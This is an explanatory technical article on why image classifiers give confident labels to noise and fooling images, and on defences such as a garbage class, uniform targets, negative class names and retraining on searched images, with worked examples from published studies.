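# Training image classifiers on garbage and outlier examples to prevent confident labels for meaningless inputs

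## Why a classifier gives confident answers to meaningless images

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. The network also returns a probability with each label, and people who build systems that use these labels tend to treat a high probability as a sign that the label is safe to use. This is reasonable for pictures that resemble the training examples. But when a picture shows nothing on the list, the network may still give a label a probability close to one, for example by labelling static as a digit or an abstract pattern as an animal. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a diagnostic system that receives a case of a disease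 missing from its training data and confidently reports a known disease, which leads to the wrong treatment.

One way to reduce such errors is to add negative examples, images that belong to none of the real classes, to the training data. A developer can label them all with an extra output class, called the garbage class, or keep the existing classes and train the network to give each the same probability on negative examples (the uniform target). Both methods help considerably with many unfamiliar images that weren't chosen to fool the network. They help much less when someone searches for an image that fools the retrained network, and this is the main difficulty.

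### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, one per class, called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

A digit classifier with ten classes might give an image a logit of 6 for the digit 3 and a logit of 0 for each of the other nine digits. Since e⁶ is about 403.4 and e⁰ is 1, the probability of a 3 is 403.4 / (403.4 + 9), or about 98%. This largest probability is the network's confidence. The same logits give the same confidence whether the image shows a neat 3, a cat or static.

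Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. A logit of −20 for the digit 3 and −26 for each of the others also gives 98%. Softmax ignores the fact that all ten scores are strongly negative, which might indicate that no digit fits. It also magnifies small differences. In the same ten-class example, a gap of 3 gives a confidence of 69%, and a gap of 9 gives 99.9%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the false confidence on strange inputs to softmax's fast-growing exponential function.

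Training widens the gaps further. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. A probability of 98% gives a loss of about 0.02, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3. The loss reaches zero only in the limit where the correct class has all the probability, so training can keep lowering it by widening the gap even after the network labels every training image correctly. Every term in the loss comes from an image of a real class, so the loss doesn't penalise a wide gap on static.

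The probabilities must also add up to one across the K classes for every possible input, so the network cannot output "none of these." The closest it can come is to produce equal logits, which in the ten-class case gives 10% to each digit, but ordinary training never requires that for a strange image. The underlying premise is that the images that arrive in use come from the same source as the training images, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. Images from that source are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution, or outliers.

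*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gives a geometric version of this explanation as its leading hypothesis. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more per class, and a class's regions can be far larger than the part its training examples fill. An image deep inside a region, far from any boundary, may get high confidence even if it is nowhere near a training image. The paper suggests that a model of how probable each image is could be used to discount such images. However, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) found that a strong model of this type, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

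### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

The geometry permits high confidence on meaningless images without settling how often it occurs. That depends heavily on the kind of image.

- **Random noise** consists of pixel values from a random generator, with no reference to the classifier.
- **Fooling images** are unrecognizable too, but come from a search for high confidence, as with the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved.
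- **Far outliers** are meaningful pictures with little in common with the real classes, such as photographs shown to a digit reader.
- **Near outliers** resemble the real classes closely, such as an animal species missing from the list.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured all of these on one ordinary digit classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. To make the searched images, they started from noise and ran an algorithm for 200 steps to raise the classifier's confidence, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

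| Input to the digit reader | Kind | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | In-distribution | 99% |
| Smoothed noise | Random noise | 46% |
| Greyscale photographs | Far outlier | 49% |
| Handwritten letters | Near outlier | 82% |
| Noise after the search | Fooling image | 100% |

Some of the 82% for letters is reasonable, since a handwritten O looks like a zero. The figure for noise varies between experiments. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on a different type of noise, and 87% on greyscale photographs. With either network, ordinary training gives no dependable protection, even against inputs this crude.

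"Near" and "far" are matters of degree, and they depend on the real classes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures the distance between datasets, and places a set of house-number images at a middle distance from one collection of small photographs but far from another. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a common benchmark for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, sorts its test sets into near and far by how hard they are to detect. This makes the rule that near outliers are harder to detect partly true by definition on that benchmark.

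A defence can work on one kind of input and barely help on another. Hein and colleagues also trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. One had ordinary training. The other had noise images as half of its training data, with an extra loss term that pushed it towards equal probabilities on them. This extra training cut mean confidence on fresh noise from 83% to 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes, without changing the error rate on real photographs. Confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80% to 33%. But it stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred other classes, many of them similar, and fell only from 100% to 98.5% on noise images found by searching for high confidence.

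The CIFAR-100 result probably arises because noise differs from photographs in texture, so the network can learn to lower its confidence on that texture alone. An unfamiliar animal has the same fur and blurred background as the familiar ones. The searched noise needs a different explanation, because it differs only slightly from images on which the second network was undecided. Training had made the network undecided on the sampled images but not on some very similar ones, which the search then found. On the digit reader, however, the same noise training held confidence at 10% even after the search.

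### Random tests and worst-case tests

Two different questions are in play here. A random test draws images from some source Q and estimates the average confidence, or the share of confident mistakes. A worst-case test fixes a set S of allowed images and looks for the one with the highest confidence. Writing c(x) for the network's confidence on image x, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[c(x)] \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{x \in S} c(x).$$

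Good results on random images are very weak evidence that a search won't find meaningless images the classifier labels confidently, because there are so many possible images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. If a tester draws 10,000 of them uniformly at random and sees no confident mistake, the true rate of mistakes is probably below 0.03%, by the usual statistical bound. But 0.03% of all the possible images is still more than 10¹⁸⁸⁴ of them. Random draws may never hit a mistake. A search has a much better chance, because each trial shows whether the last change raised the confidence.

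A simple random search can find meaningless images that a classifier labels with confidence. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) starts from a black image, picks one colour channel of one pixel at random, gives it a random value, and keeps the change only if it raises the probability of a chosen class. It repeats this step 50,000 times for each ImageNet class. The median confidence in the chosen class reached 98.0% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, a later design. The search changed fewer than 4% of the pixels, and the resulting images look like dark canvases with scattered coloured dots.

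Failing to find meaningless images that a classifier labels confidently is weak evidence of safety, since a longer search may succeed. A repeat of an older evolutionary search on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, produced a median confidence of only 26% with 8,000 trials per class, but 99.9% with 50,000.

Softmax cannot be the whole explanation, because similar searches work on networks that do not use it to score the match. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) attacked image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that software can compare with other pictures or with text. They edited a white canvas to make the encoder match it to one chosen class description out of a thousand. With OpenCLIP, the chosen description ranked first 94% of the time, after edits to about 0.3% of the colour values. The edited canvases had an average similarity to the description of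 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class and 0.18 for the blank canvas. Random dots placed without a search did not have this effect, so testing the encoder on randomly speckled canvases would have missed the problem.

### Two measures of detection

A developer can reject outliers by flagging every image whose confidence falls below a set threshold. This may work even when confidence on outliers is far too high, as long as it is higher still on the images the classifier is meant to label. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit reader had a mean confidence of 87% on photographs, but its confidence on digits was usually higher. Researchers therefore measure how well ranking images by confidence separates outliers from the rest.

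The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as more outlying than a random in-distribution image, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Another common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive group. Here is an invented test with 20 digits and 20 outliers:

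| Confidence | Digits | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0 | 1 |
| 99% | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 16 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 |

There are 400 ways to pair a digit with an outlier. Each of the 16 outliers at 40% ranks below 19 digits, which makes 304 correct pairs. Each of the three at 95% ranks below ten digits, which adds 30, and the last outlier ranks below none. AUROC is therefore 334 / 400, or 83.5%.

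For the same network and images, FPR95 depends on which group counts as positive. If the digits are positive, the confidence threshold must accept 19 of the 20 digits, so it sits just below 90%. It also accepts four of the 20 outliers, so FPR95 is 20%. If the outliers are positive, the threshold must flag 19 of them, so it sits just above 95%. It also flags ten of the 20 digits, so FPR95 is 50%.

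Papers in this field define FPR95 in two ways. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes this second convention as the common one in work on images, but *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), which studies the extra class, uses the first.

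For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 is 34.9% in the 2018 paper and 53.0% in the 2022 paper. These figures aren't comparable, because they measure different errors on different test images. AUROC avoids the first problem, since it stays the same whichever group counts as positive. But it still compares randomly drawn examples, so it depends on which outliers are in the test set. For Hein and colleagues' ordinary digit classifier, AUROC was 99.8% on noise but 3.1% on the same kind of noise after a search for images that raised the network's confidence, so the network was nearly always more confident about the searched noise than about a real digit.

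## The extra class for garbage: how it works and where it came from

A garbage class is an extra softmax output that can receive the probability when no real class fits. In a digit reader, it would be an eleventh output meaning "not a digit." Classifiers usually divide the entire input space among the training classes. Roos (2020) examines this arrangement as a cause of a related weakness, which is that small changes to a real image can change its label.

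The garbage class's logit can be a constant, the same for every image, or the network can learn to compute it from the image by training on negative examples. A constant is simpler and needs no negative examples, but it does little to prevent a confident label when an image produces a high logit for a real class.

### A constant garbage logit

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, included a constant of this kind in a loss for LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten characters. The network's last layer holds a template of 84 numbers for each character. It compares each template with 84 numbers computed from the image, and outputs the squared distance between them as a penalty, so a small penalty means a good fit. For an image whose correct class is c, with penalties y₁ to y_K, the loss is

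$$L = y_c + \log\left(e^{-j} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-y_i}\right)$$

where j is a positive constant. Training minimises the average of this loss over the training images. If we treat each negative penalty as a logit, so that z_i = −y_i, the same loss becomes

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{-j} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}.$$

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy with one extra class, whose logit is always −j. LeCun and colleagues call this the "rubbish" class. Its probability is e^(−j) divided by the same denominator used for the other classes.

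According to the paper, the constant keeps training from pushing up penalties that are already very large. Raising the penalty y_i of a wrong class lowers the loss at a rate equal to that class's probability, which is always less than e^(j − y_i). Once the penalty exceeds j by 10, the rate is below 0.00005, so raising the penalty further barely lowers the loss.

The constant also makes the absolute size of the penalties matter. Suppose j is 10, and an odd shape gets a penalty of 30 for one digit and 40 for each of the other nine. Without the constant, softmax would give the first digit a probability of 99.96%, because softmax depends only on the differences between penalties. With the constant, that digit's probability is about two in a billion, and nearly all the rest goes to the rubbish class.

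In a network with ordinary logits, which can be positive, the constant may be of little use. Take the earlier digit reader, with a logit of 6 for the digit 3 and 0 for each of the others. A constant garbage logit of 2 adds e², or about 7.4, to the denominator:

$$\frac{403.4}{403.4 + 9 + 7.4} \approx 96\%.$$

Confidence has fallen only from 98% to 96%. A constant of 8.2 would lower it to 10%, but it would also lower confidence to 10% for a neat 3 with the same logits. If the logits were −20 and −26 instead, a constant of 2 would cut confidence from 98% to less than one in a billion. So a constant helps only where the logits for all the real classes are low, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that they are low on static.

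LeNet-5's distance-based outputs help somewhat. LeCun and colleagues preferred them partly because each responds only within a limited region, and unusual patterns are more likely to fall outside it. However, that region lies in the space of the 84 computed numbers, not pixels, so the earlier layers might still turn a meaningless image into numbers close to a template. The loss above doesn't discourage this, because each of its terms comes from an image with a correct character.

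### A learned garbage logit

For the second form, the developer adds an output g(x) to the last layer and collects negative examples with the label "garbage." The softmax now covers K + 1 classes, and the probability of garbage is

$$p_g = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}.$$

On a negative example the loss is −log p_g. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = p_g - 1 = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k.$$

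Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. On a garbage image, it lowers each real class's logit in proportion to that class's probability, so the logit of the class with the most false confidence falls fastest. It raises the garbage logit in proportion to the total probability of the real classes. On a real image, the garbage logit's derivative is p_g, so training lowers it.

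Suppose static produces the same logits as before, 6 for the digit 3 and 0 for the other digits, and the garbage logit starts at 0. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits.

| Output | Logit before | Derivative of the loss | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 3 | 6 | 0.976 | 5.02 |
| Each other digit | 0 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Garbage | 0 | −0.998 | 1.00 |

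Confidence falls from 97.6% to 92.9%. Actual training changes the network's weights rather than changing its logits directly, and all images share those weights. A step taken for one patch of static therefore also changes the logits of other images. As a result, the network can learn to reject static it has never seen, but it can also come to reject some real digits.

After enough steps, the garbage logit might reach 8.2 on static and −5 on a neat 3. Even if the digit logits stayed the same on both images, confidence would be 10% on the static and 98% on the 3, which a constant garbage logit could not achieve. But the network learns which features should raise the garbage logit only from the negative examples in its training data.

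The derivatives shrink towards zero as the garbage class takes nearly all the probability, so training may leave a wide gap between the digit logits on static. The uniform target instead pushes that gap towards zero.

*Using null samples to shape decision spaces and defend against adversarial attacks*, published in Towards Data Science, describes one design with a learned class. The negative examples for its digit classifier are uniform noise, images that mix several digits, and images with shuffled tiles. The last two kinds contain real pen strokes, so the network cannot tell them from digits just by checking for strokes.

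Choosing the negative examples is harder in an application. Warden, in *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, describes a phone app that recognised plant diseases well on leaves but labelled a computer keyboard as a damaged crop. He suggests an "unknown" class as the obvious start, then lists the decisions the developer must make, such as which of the almost limitless other objects to include and how many of each. Close lookalikes are a particular problem. If the developer puts an unlisted dog breed in the unknown class, and it looks almost the same as a listed one, the classifier will probably label many images of the listed breed "unknown" as well.

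The share of negative examples matters too, because a network learns how common each class was in training. Suppose half of the training images are garbage, but only one in a hundred images is garbage when the network is in use. The odds of garbage then fall from 1:1 to 1:99. If the images within each group are otherwise like those in training, the learned garbage logit is too high by ln 99, or about 4.6. Developers can subtract this amount if they know the true share, but for an app that the public can point at anything, they may have little more than a guess.

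For the plant app, Warden also suggests a separate network that checks for leaves before the disease classifier runs. This network still needs negative examples, but it can learn the easier task of distinguishing leaves from a random selection of other photographs. Adding it leaves the disease classifier's logits unchanged.

### Network inversion and early negative training

Researchers were searching for inputs that produce a chosen output well before anyone called the results fooling images. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed a method that runs a trained network backwards, in a sense. The user picks a target output t, such as a high value for "3" and low values for the other digits, and a starting input. The algorithm keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly changes the input x to reduce the squared error between the network's output f(x) and the target:

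$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, \nabla_x \lVert f(x) - t \rVert^2$$

Here η sets the size of each step. The result depends on the starting point, since many inputs can give nearly the same output. Linden and Kindermann proposed the method for several purposes, including testing a network's reliability. If the search ends at a picture that nobody would call a 3, it has found a mistake that a test on ordinary digits would miss.

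In a post to a neural-network newsgroup, Linden (1992) described how to use such mistakes for training. Inversion produces counterexamples close to the boundaries between classes, a person gives each its correct label, and further training on them moves the boundaries. The post credits R. J. Williams with the first publication on inversion, in 1986. It doesn't propose a garbage class, but a person who labels counterexamples needs some such label when the picture shows no digit at all. (A later section covers experiments that retrain networks on fooling images in this way.)

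Researchers called negative examples "rubbish" before LeNet-5. Bromley and Denker published *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* in 1993. Bromley also contributed to the cheque reader that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, which had its own rubbish class.

In the 1990s, an alternative to training on negative examples was to change the network so that it responds only near its training data. Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset compared the two approaches in *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks* (1995). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network made of layers of simple units. The abstract lists three alternatives to negative training: units with a Gaussian response, direct connections from the input to the output layer, and radial basis function networks.

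The reason for changing the units is geometric. A standard unit of the time computed a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x + b, and passed it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. Once an input is far enough on one side of the unit's boundary, the response stays near its maximum however much further away the input moves. A Gaussian unit instead computes something like exp(−(w·x + b)²), which is large only in a band around the boundary. Several such bands at different angles can enclose a class. A radial basis function unit typically responds to the distance from a centre c:

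$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

At a distance of five times the width σ, the response is below 0.000004. A network of such units can reject distant inputs without being trained on negative examples, as long as its outputs don't go through a plain softmax, which would rescale even tiny values to add up to one. But pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. A 3 shifted a few pixels to the side can be further from the original than a different digit is, so the units need either many centres or good features from earlier layers.

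The doctoral thesis behind that paper, *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Vasconcelos, 1995), tested these designs on handwritten characters. In the main type of experiment, the network learned digits, and letters served as the unfamiliar patterns. The tables report both the share of letters rejected and the share of digits recognised, which makes sense because a network could reject every letter by rejecting everything. The thesis also inverted the networks, including one with negative training, to see how closely the patterns they accepted resembled real digits. This search for accepted patterns came nearly two decades before Nguyen and colleagues evolved their fooling images.

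### Negative examples from the same scenes

Developers can choose negative examples more easily when the system produces garbage in normal use. In the cheque reader, a program first cut the handwriting into pieces of ink, and the network then tried to recognise each piece or group of pieces. Because the boundaries between characters were unknown, the program tried many cuts, and the resulting images were often fragments or two characters joined together. The network scored each image on 95 printable characters and a rubbish class. LeCun and colleagues report that it first trained on 500,000 images of characters, and that its early training also included rejecting non-characters left by bad cuts.

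On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, made errors on 1% and rejected 17%. An earlier system read 68% correctly, with the same error rate, and rejected 31%. These figures cannot show how much the rubbish class helped. The paper credits the improvement to a bigger network with more training data, better use of the grammar of cheque amounts, and easier tuning. The rejections also apply to whole cheques, which the system passed to a person when its confidence in the amount was too low.

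The label "rubbish" was sometimes arbitrary. The right half of a 4 can look just like a 1, so people labelling fragments struggle to be consistent about whether to call it a 1 or a non-character. The paper's solution was to train on whole strings. A person supplied only the correct amount, not a label for each fragment, and training favoured the combination of cuts and labels that produced that amount.

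Object detectors, which find and label the objects in a photograph, have the same problem with boxes instead of cuts. Many of them classify a large number of candidate boxes, each as one of K kinds of object or as background. Most boxes contain no complete object, so without a background class the detector would label patches of empty sky as cars or dogs.

In Fast R-CNN, an influential detector from 2015, the labels come from boxes that people draw around the true objects. The training program scores each candidate box against these by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A candidate whose best score is at least 0.5 gets the label of the matching object, and one whose best score is between 0.1 and 0.5 gets the label "background." About three quarters of the boxes in each training batch are background. Many of them contain part of an object, so the network has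 to learn more than how to tell an object's texture from its surroundings, such as fur from grass.

This largely settles which negative examples to use. They require no labeling beyond the boxes people have already drawn, and they come from the same cameras and scenes as the objects. If the detector is later used in similar scenes, the background there will resemble its training examples. But this advantage doesn't extend to unrelated inputs, such as synthetic patterns. Street photographs contain plenty of road and sky but no such patterns, so a low error rate on street background is little evidence that the detector will reject them.

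"Background" also differs in meaning from "garbage." It covers whatever people didn't mark, including recognisable objects of kinds that aren't on the list. If the list has no wheelbarrow, the detector learns to treat the wheelbarrows in its training photographs as background. This is correct for a detector that must report only listed objects, but it is a drawback if the developer wants an alert when something unfamiliar appears, because the network has learned to ignore some unfamiliar objects.

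### Negative class names for vision-language models

With models that compare images with text, a developer can add garbage classes without collecting any negative images. To build a classifier from CLIP, the best-known example, the developer writes a phrase for each class, so adding a class only requires writing another phrase. The classifier divides the image's similarity to each phrase by a small constant called the temperature, then applies softmax.

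NegLabel, a method from 2024, uses this to detect outliers. It starts with a large dictionary of words and selects those that CLIP's text encoder places far from the real class names. These become the negative names. If s_k is the image's similarity to real name k, n_m its similarity to negative name m, and τ the temperature, the basic score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_m e^{n_m/\tau}}.$$

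A low score marks the image as an outlier. The negative names together act as a garbage class whose logit changes with the image, even though the developer hasn't trained the network on any negative examples. With a temperature of 0.01, small differences in similarity change the score a lot. If there is only one real name and one negative name, and the image has a similarity of 0.25 to the real name and 0.28 to the negative one, the score is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5%.

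A large vocabulary covers more kinds of unfamiliar object, but it can also lower the scores of familiar images. Suppose an image fits one real name well, and each of 1,000 negative names has a similarity 0.05 lower. A single negative name would barely affect the score, because its term is only e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, times that of the real name. But the thousand terms add up to 6.7 times the real one, and the score drops to 13%. NegLabel reduces this effect by dividing the negative names into groups, computing a score with each group, and averaging the results. With ten groups of 100 names, the score in this example would be about 60%.

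The choice of negative names can also cause errors. If "dog" is a real class and "spaniel" is a negative name, a photograph of a spaniel may match the negative name better and count as an outlier. NegRefine, a successor from 2025, removes proper nouns and negative names that are subcategories of the real classes. It also adjusts the score for images that match several names, since a photograph can show both an object from a real class and something else.

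Negative names work best for unfamiliar things that have a name. Static and abstract patterns may not be close to any word in the list, and the result then depends on which poor match scores highest. Adding names also leaves CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so the searches in *SPOOK*, which edited a white canvas until it matched a chosen description better than 999 others, could in principle continue until the canvas also matched that description better than the negative names.

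## Retraining a network on the images that fooled it

A search for fooling images also supplies negative examples. A developer can label the images as garbage, retrain the network on them, and then search again using the retrained network's scores. The new search is needed to test the retrained network because a network usually learns to reject images very similar to those it trained on, and it may do so even if other images still fool it.

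Nguyen and colleagues ran this experiment on two networks, a version of LeNet trained on MNIST digits and AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Retraining gave LeNet no lasting protection. It made AlexNet much harder to fool, but they report testing the retrained AlexNet only with the same type of search that had produced its negative examples.

### How the search makes its images

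The search used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. For each class, the program stores the image that has scored highest so far. At each step it picks a stored image at random, makes random changes to a copy, and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher than the stored image for any class, it takes that image's place. A changed copy of the best image for one kind of lizard can therefore become the best image for another. The program needs only the network's output probabilities, not its weights.

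The search's results depend on how the program represents an image. In a direct encoding, the program stores every pixel value separately, starts from random noise, and changes some of the values at each step. The resulting images fooled LeNet with a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 generations. On AlexNet, the median was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the search exceeded 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

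For the retraining experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used an indirect encoding. A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its brightness or colour. Running it on every pixel draws the picture. Its units apply simple functions such as sines and Gaussians, which produce repetition and symmetry. For example, with x and y running from −1 to 1, a CPPN might compute

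$$\text{brightness}(x, y) = \sin(10y) + e^{-4x^2}.$$

The sine draws horizontal stripes and the Gaussian adds a bright vertical bar down the middle. If a mutation changes the 10 to 20, the number of stripes doubles. With a direct encoding, doubling the stripes would require coordinated changes to tens of thousands of pixel values.

AlexNet's median confidence on images evolved with CPPNs reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as its median of 86.7% on real photographs that it labels correctly. The images were still unrecognizable, though many contained some feature of the class. The "starfish," for instance, had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

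The CPPN encoding can produce recognizable pictures. On a website called PicBreeder, people have bred CPPN images by repeatedly choosing the ones they like, and many of the results look like familiar objects. But a search guided by a classifier can succeed by producing only the features that distinguish one class from the others, without assembling them into an object.

### Fifteen rounds on handwritten digits

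The retraining loop had four steps:

1. Train a network on the n real classes.
2. Evolve CPPN images that the network assigns to those classes with high confidence.
3. Add a sample of images from the search to the training data as class n+1.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged data and search again.

Every round used the same garbage class, because an image that fooled any of the networks belongs in it. The samples came from both the first and last generations of the search, so the class also included early patterns that the search hadn't yet refined.

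For MNIST, the first round added 6,000 images from 300 runs of the search, to match the size of the digit classes. Each later round added 1,000 more. The table shows all 15 networks, with each network's median confidence on the images that a new search found for it.

| Network | Search images in training | Error on real digits | Median confidence of new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94% | 99.99% |
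| 2 | 6,000 | 0.87% | 97.42% |
| 3 | 7,000 | 0.87% | 99.83% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.83% | 72.52% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 0.96% | 97.55% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.99% | 99.68% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 0.98% | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 1.01% | 99.96% |
| 9 | 13,000 | 0.86% | 99.51% |
| 10 | 14,000 | 0.94% | 99.48% |
| 11 | 15,000 | 0.93% | 98.62% |
| 12 | 16,000 | 0.98% | 99.97% |
| 13 | 17,000 | 0.90% | 99.93% |
| 14 | 18,000 | 0.96% | 99.15% |
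| 15 | 19,000 | 0.95% | 99.15% |

The fourth and seventh networks were somewhat harder to fool, but each time the improvement disappeared in the next round. By the fifteenth network, the garbage class made up about a quarter of the training data, but the median confidence was still 99.15%. The error rate on real digits stayed close to 1%.

The published error rates also show how misleading a test on old fooling images would have been. The fifteenth network made 95 mistakes on 10,000 held-out digits. When the test set also included 2,300 held-out images from the earlier searches, its error rate was 0.79%, or about 97 mistakes in total. So it mislabelled only about two of those 2,300 images. It had learned to recognise the output of the previous 14 rounds almost perfectly, yet a new search against it succeeded about as well as the search against the original network. (A later section examines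 why new fooling images remain possible however many old ones the training data includes.)

### One round on ImageNet

For AlexNet, Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 images that had fooled it in a 1,001st class and trained a new network. They ran only one round, which took about ten days of training on a graphics processor. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

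Retraining didn't prevent fooling unless the garbage class was much larger than the others. It had 9,000 images, about seven times the usual 1,300 per class. On MNIST, however, making the garbage class larger than the others brought no benefit.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. This is plausible, because smooth shading and exact repetition are common in CPPN images but rare in photographs. An MNIST digit is a few light strokes on a dark background, and a CPPN can imitate that more closely than it can a photograph.

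The retrained network also put 45 of 70 images from PicBreeder (64%) in the garbage class, although it had not been trained on CPPN images like these. It had apparently learned to detect the style of CPPN images in general, which helps explain why the new search did so badly. But a person could recognise objects in these pictures, so the network was rejecting them for how they were drawn, not for being meaningless.

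If the network mainly learned a style, its resistance may not extend to meaningless images in other styles. The paper reports only the CPPN search against the retrained AlexNet, so the result shows resistance to one family of images. A gradient search much like network inversion had also produced mostly unrecognizable images that the original AlexNet labelled with 99.99% confidence. *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2020) introduced another family, images of a single colour with a few altered pixels, which have none of the shading or repetition of CPPN images. A median confidence of 11.7% is also compatible with much higher confidence for some classes.

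### Noise and a single gradient step

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that it was unnecessary to evolve images to fool a classifier, except perhaps on ImageNet. They attributed confident answers to meaningless inputs to classifiers behaving too much like linear functions. A linear score w·x keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the weights, however far it gets from the training data.

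Many tiny changes also add up. If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m, and each pixel changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

For a 784-pixel digit image and an average weight of 0.05, changing each pixel by 0.1 raises a class's logit by about 3.9. If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds of that class by about 50.

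Goodfellow and colleagues tested how common the problem is by feeding 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. Their main classifier was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
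| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, a linear model | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 0% | No errors |

Removing the softmax helped but left most of the errors. The linear model also failed on most of the noise, so a model doesn't have to be deep to have this problem. The RBF network made no errors, because its units respond only near their centres. But its mean confidence on real digits was only 60.6%, and Goodfellow and colleagues found deeper versions hard to train.

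Each pixel value in the noise came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so about two thirds of the values fell outside the 0-to-1 range of real pixels. If scores grow with distance from the data, this noise should produce more errors than noise within that range.

Plain noise tends to fool a network into predicting only a few classes. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network made errors on 93.4% of the noise samples, but labelled about half of these "frog" and none "airplane." To get a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues took a noise sample and moved it one step in the direction that raised that class's probability. This worked 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes. For "airplane," the hardest class, it worked 24.7% of the time, so it would take about four attempts on average, while an evolutionary search might take thousands of generations.

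They then trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary images. But changing a noise sample by a single gradient step could still fool the network. The paper doesn't report how often this worked, so it is unclear how much the training protected the network, if at all. The result does show that a network can make no errors on random noise and still make errors on inputs very close to it.

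Noise training doesn't always fail this way. Hein and colleagues trained a digit classifier on noise, and it withstood a search for images that would fool it. They used a different kind of noise, and their search could change each pixel only by a limited amount, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Repeating the test on newer networks

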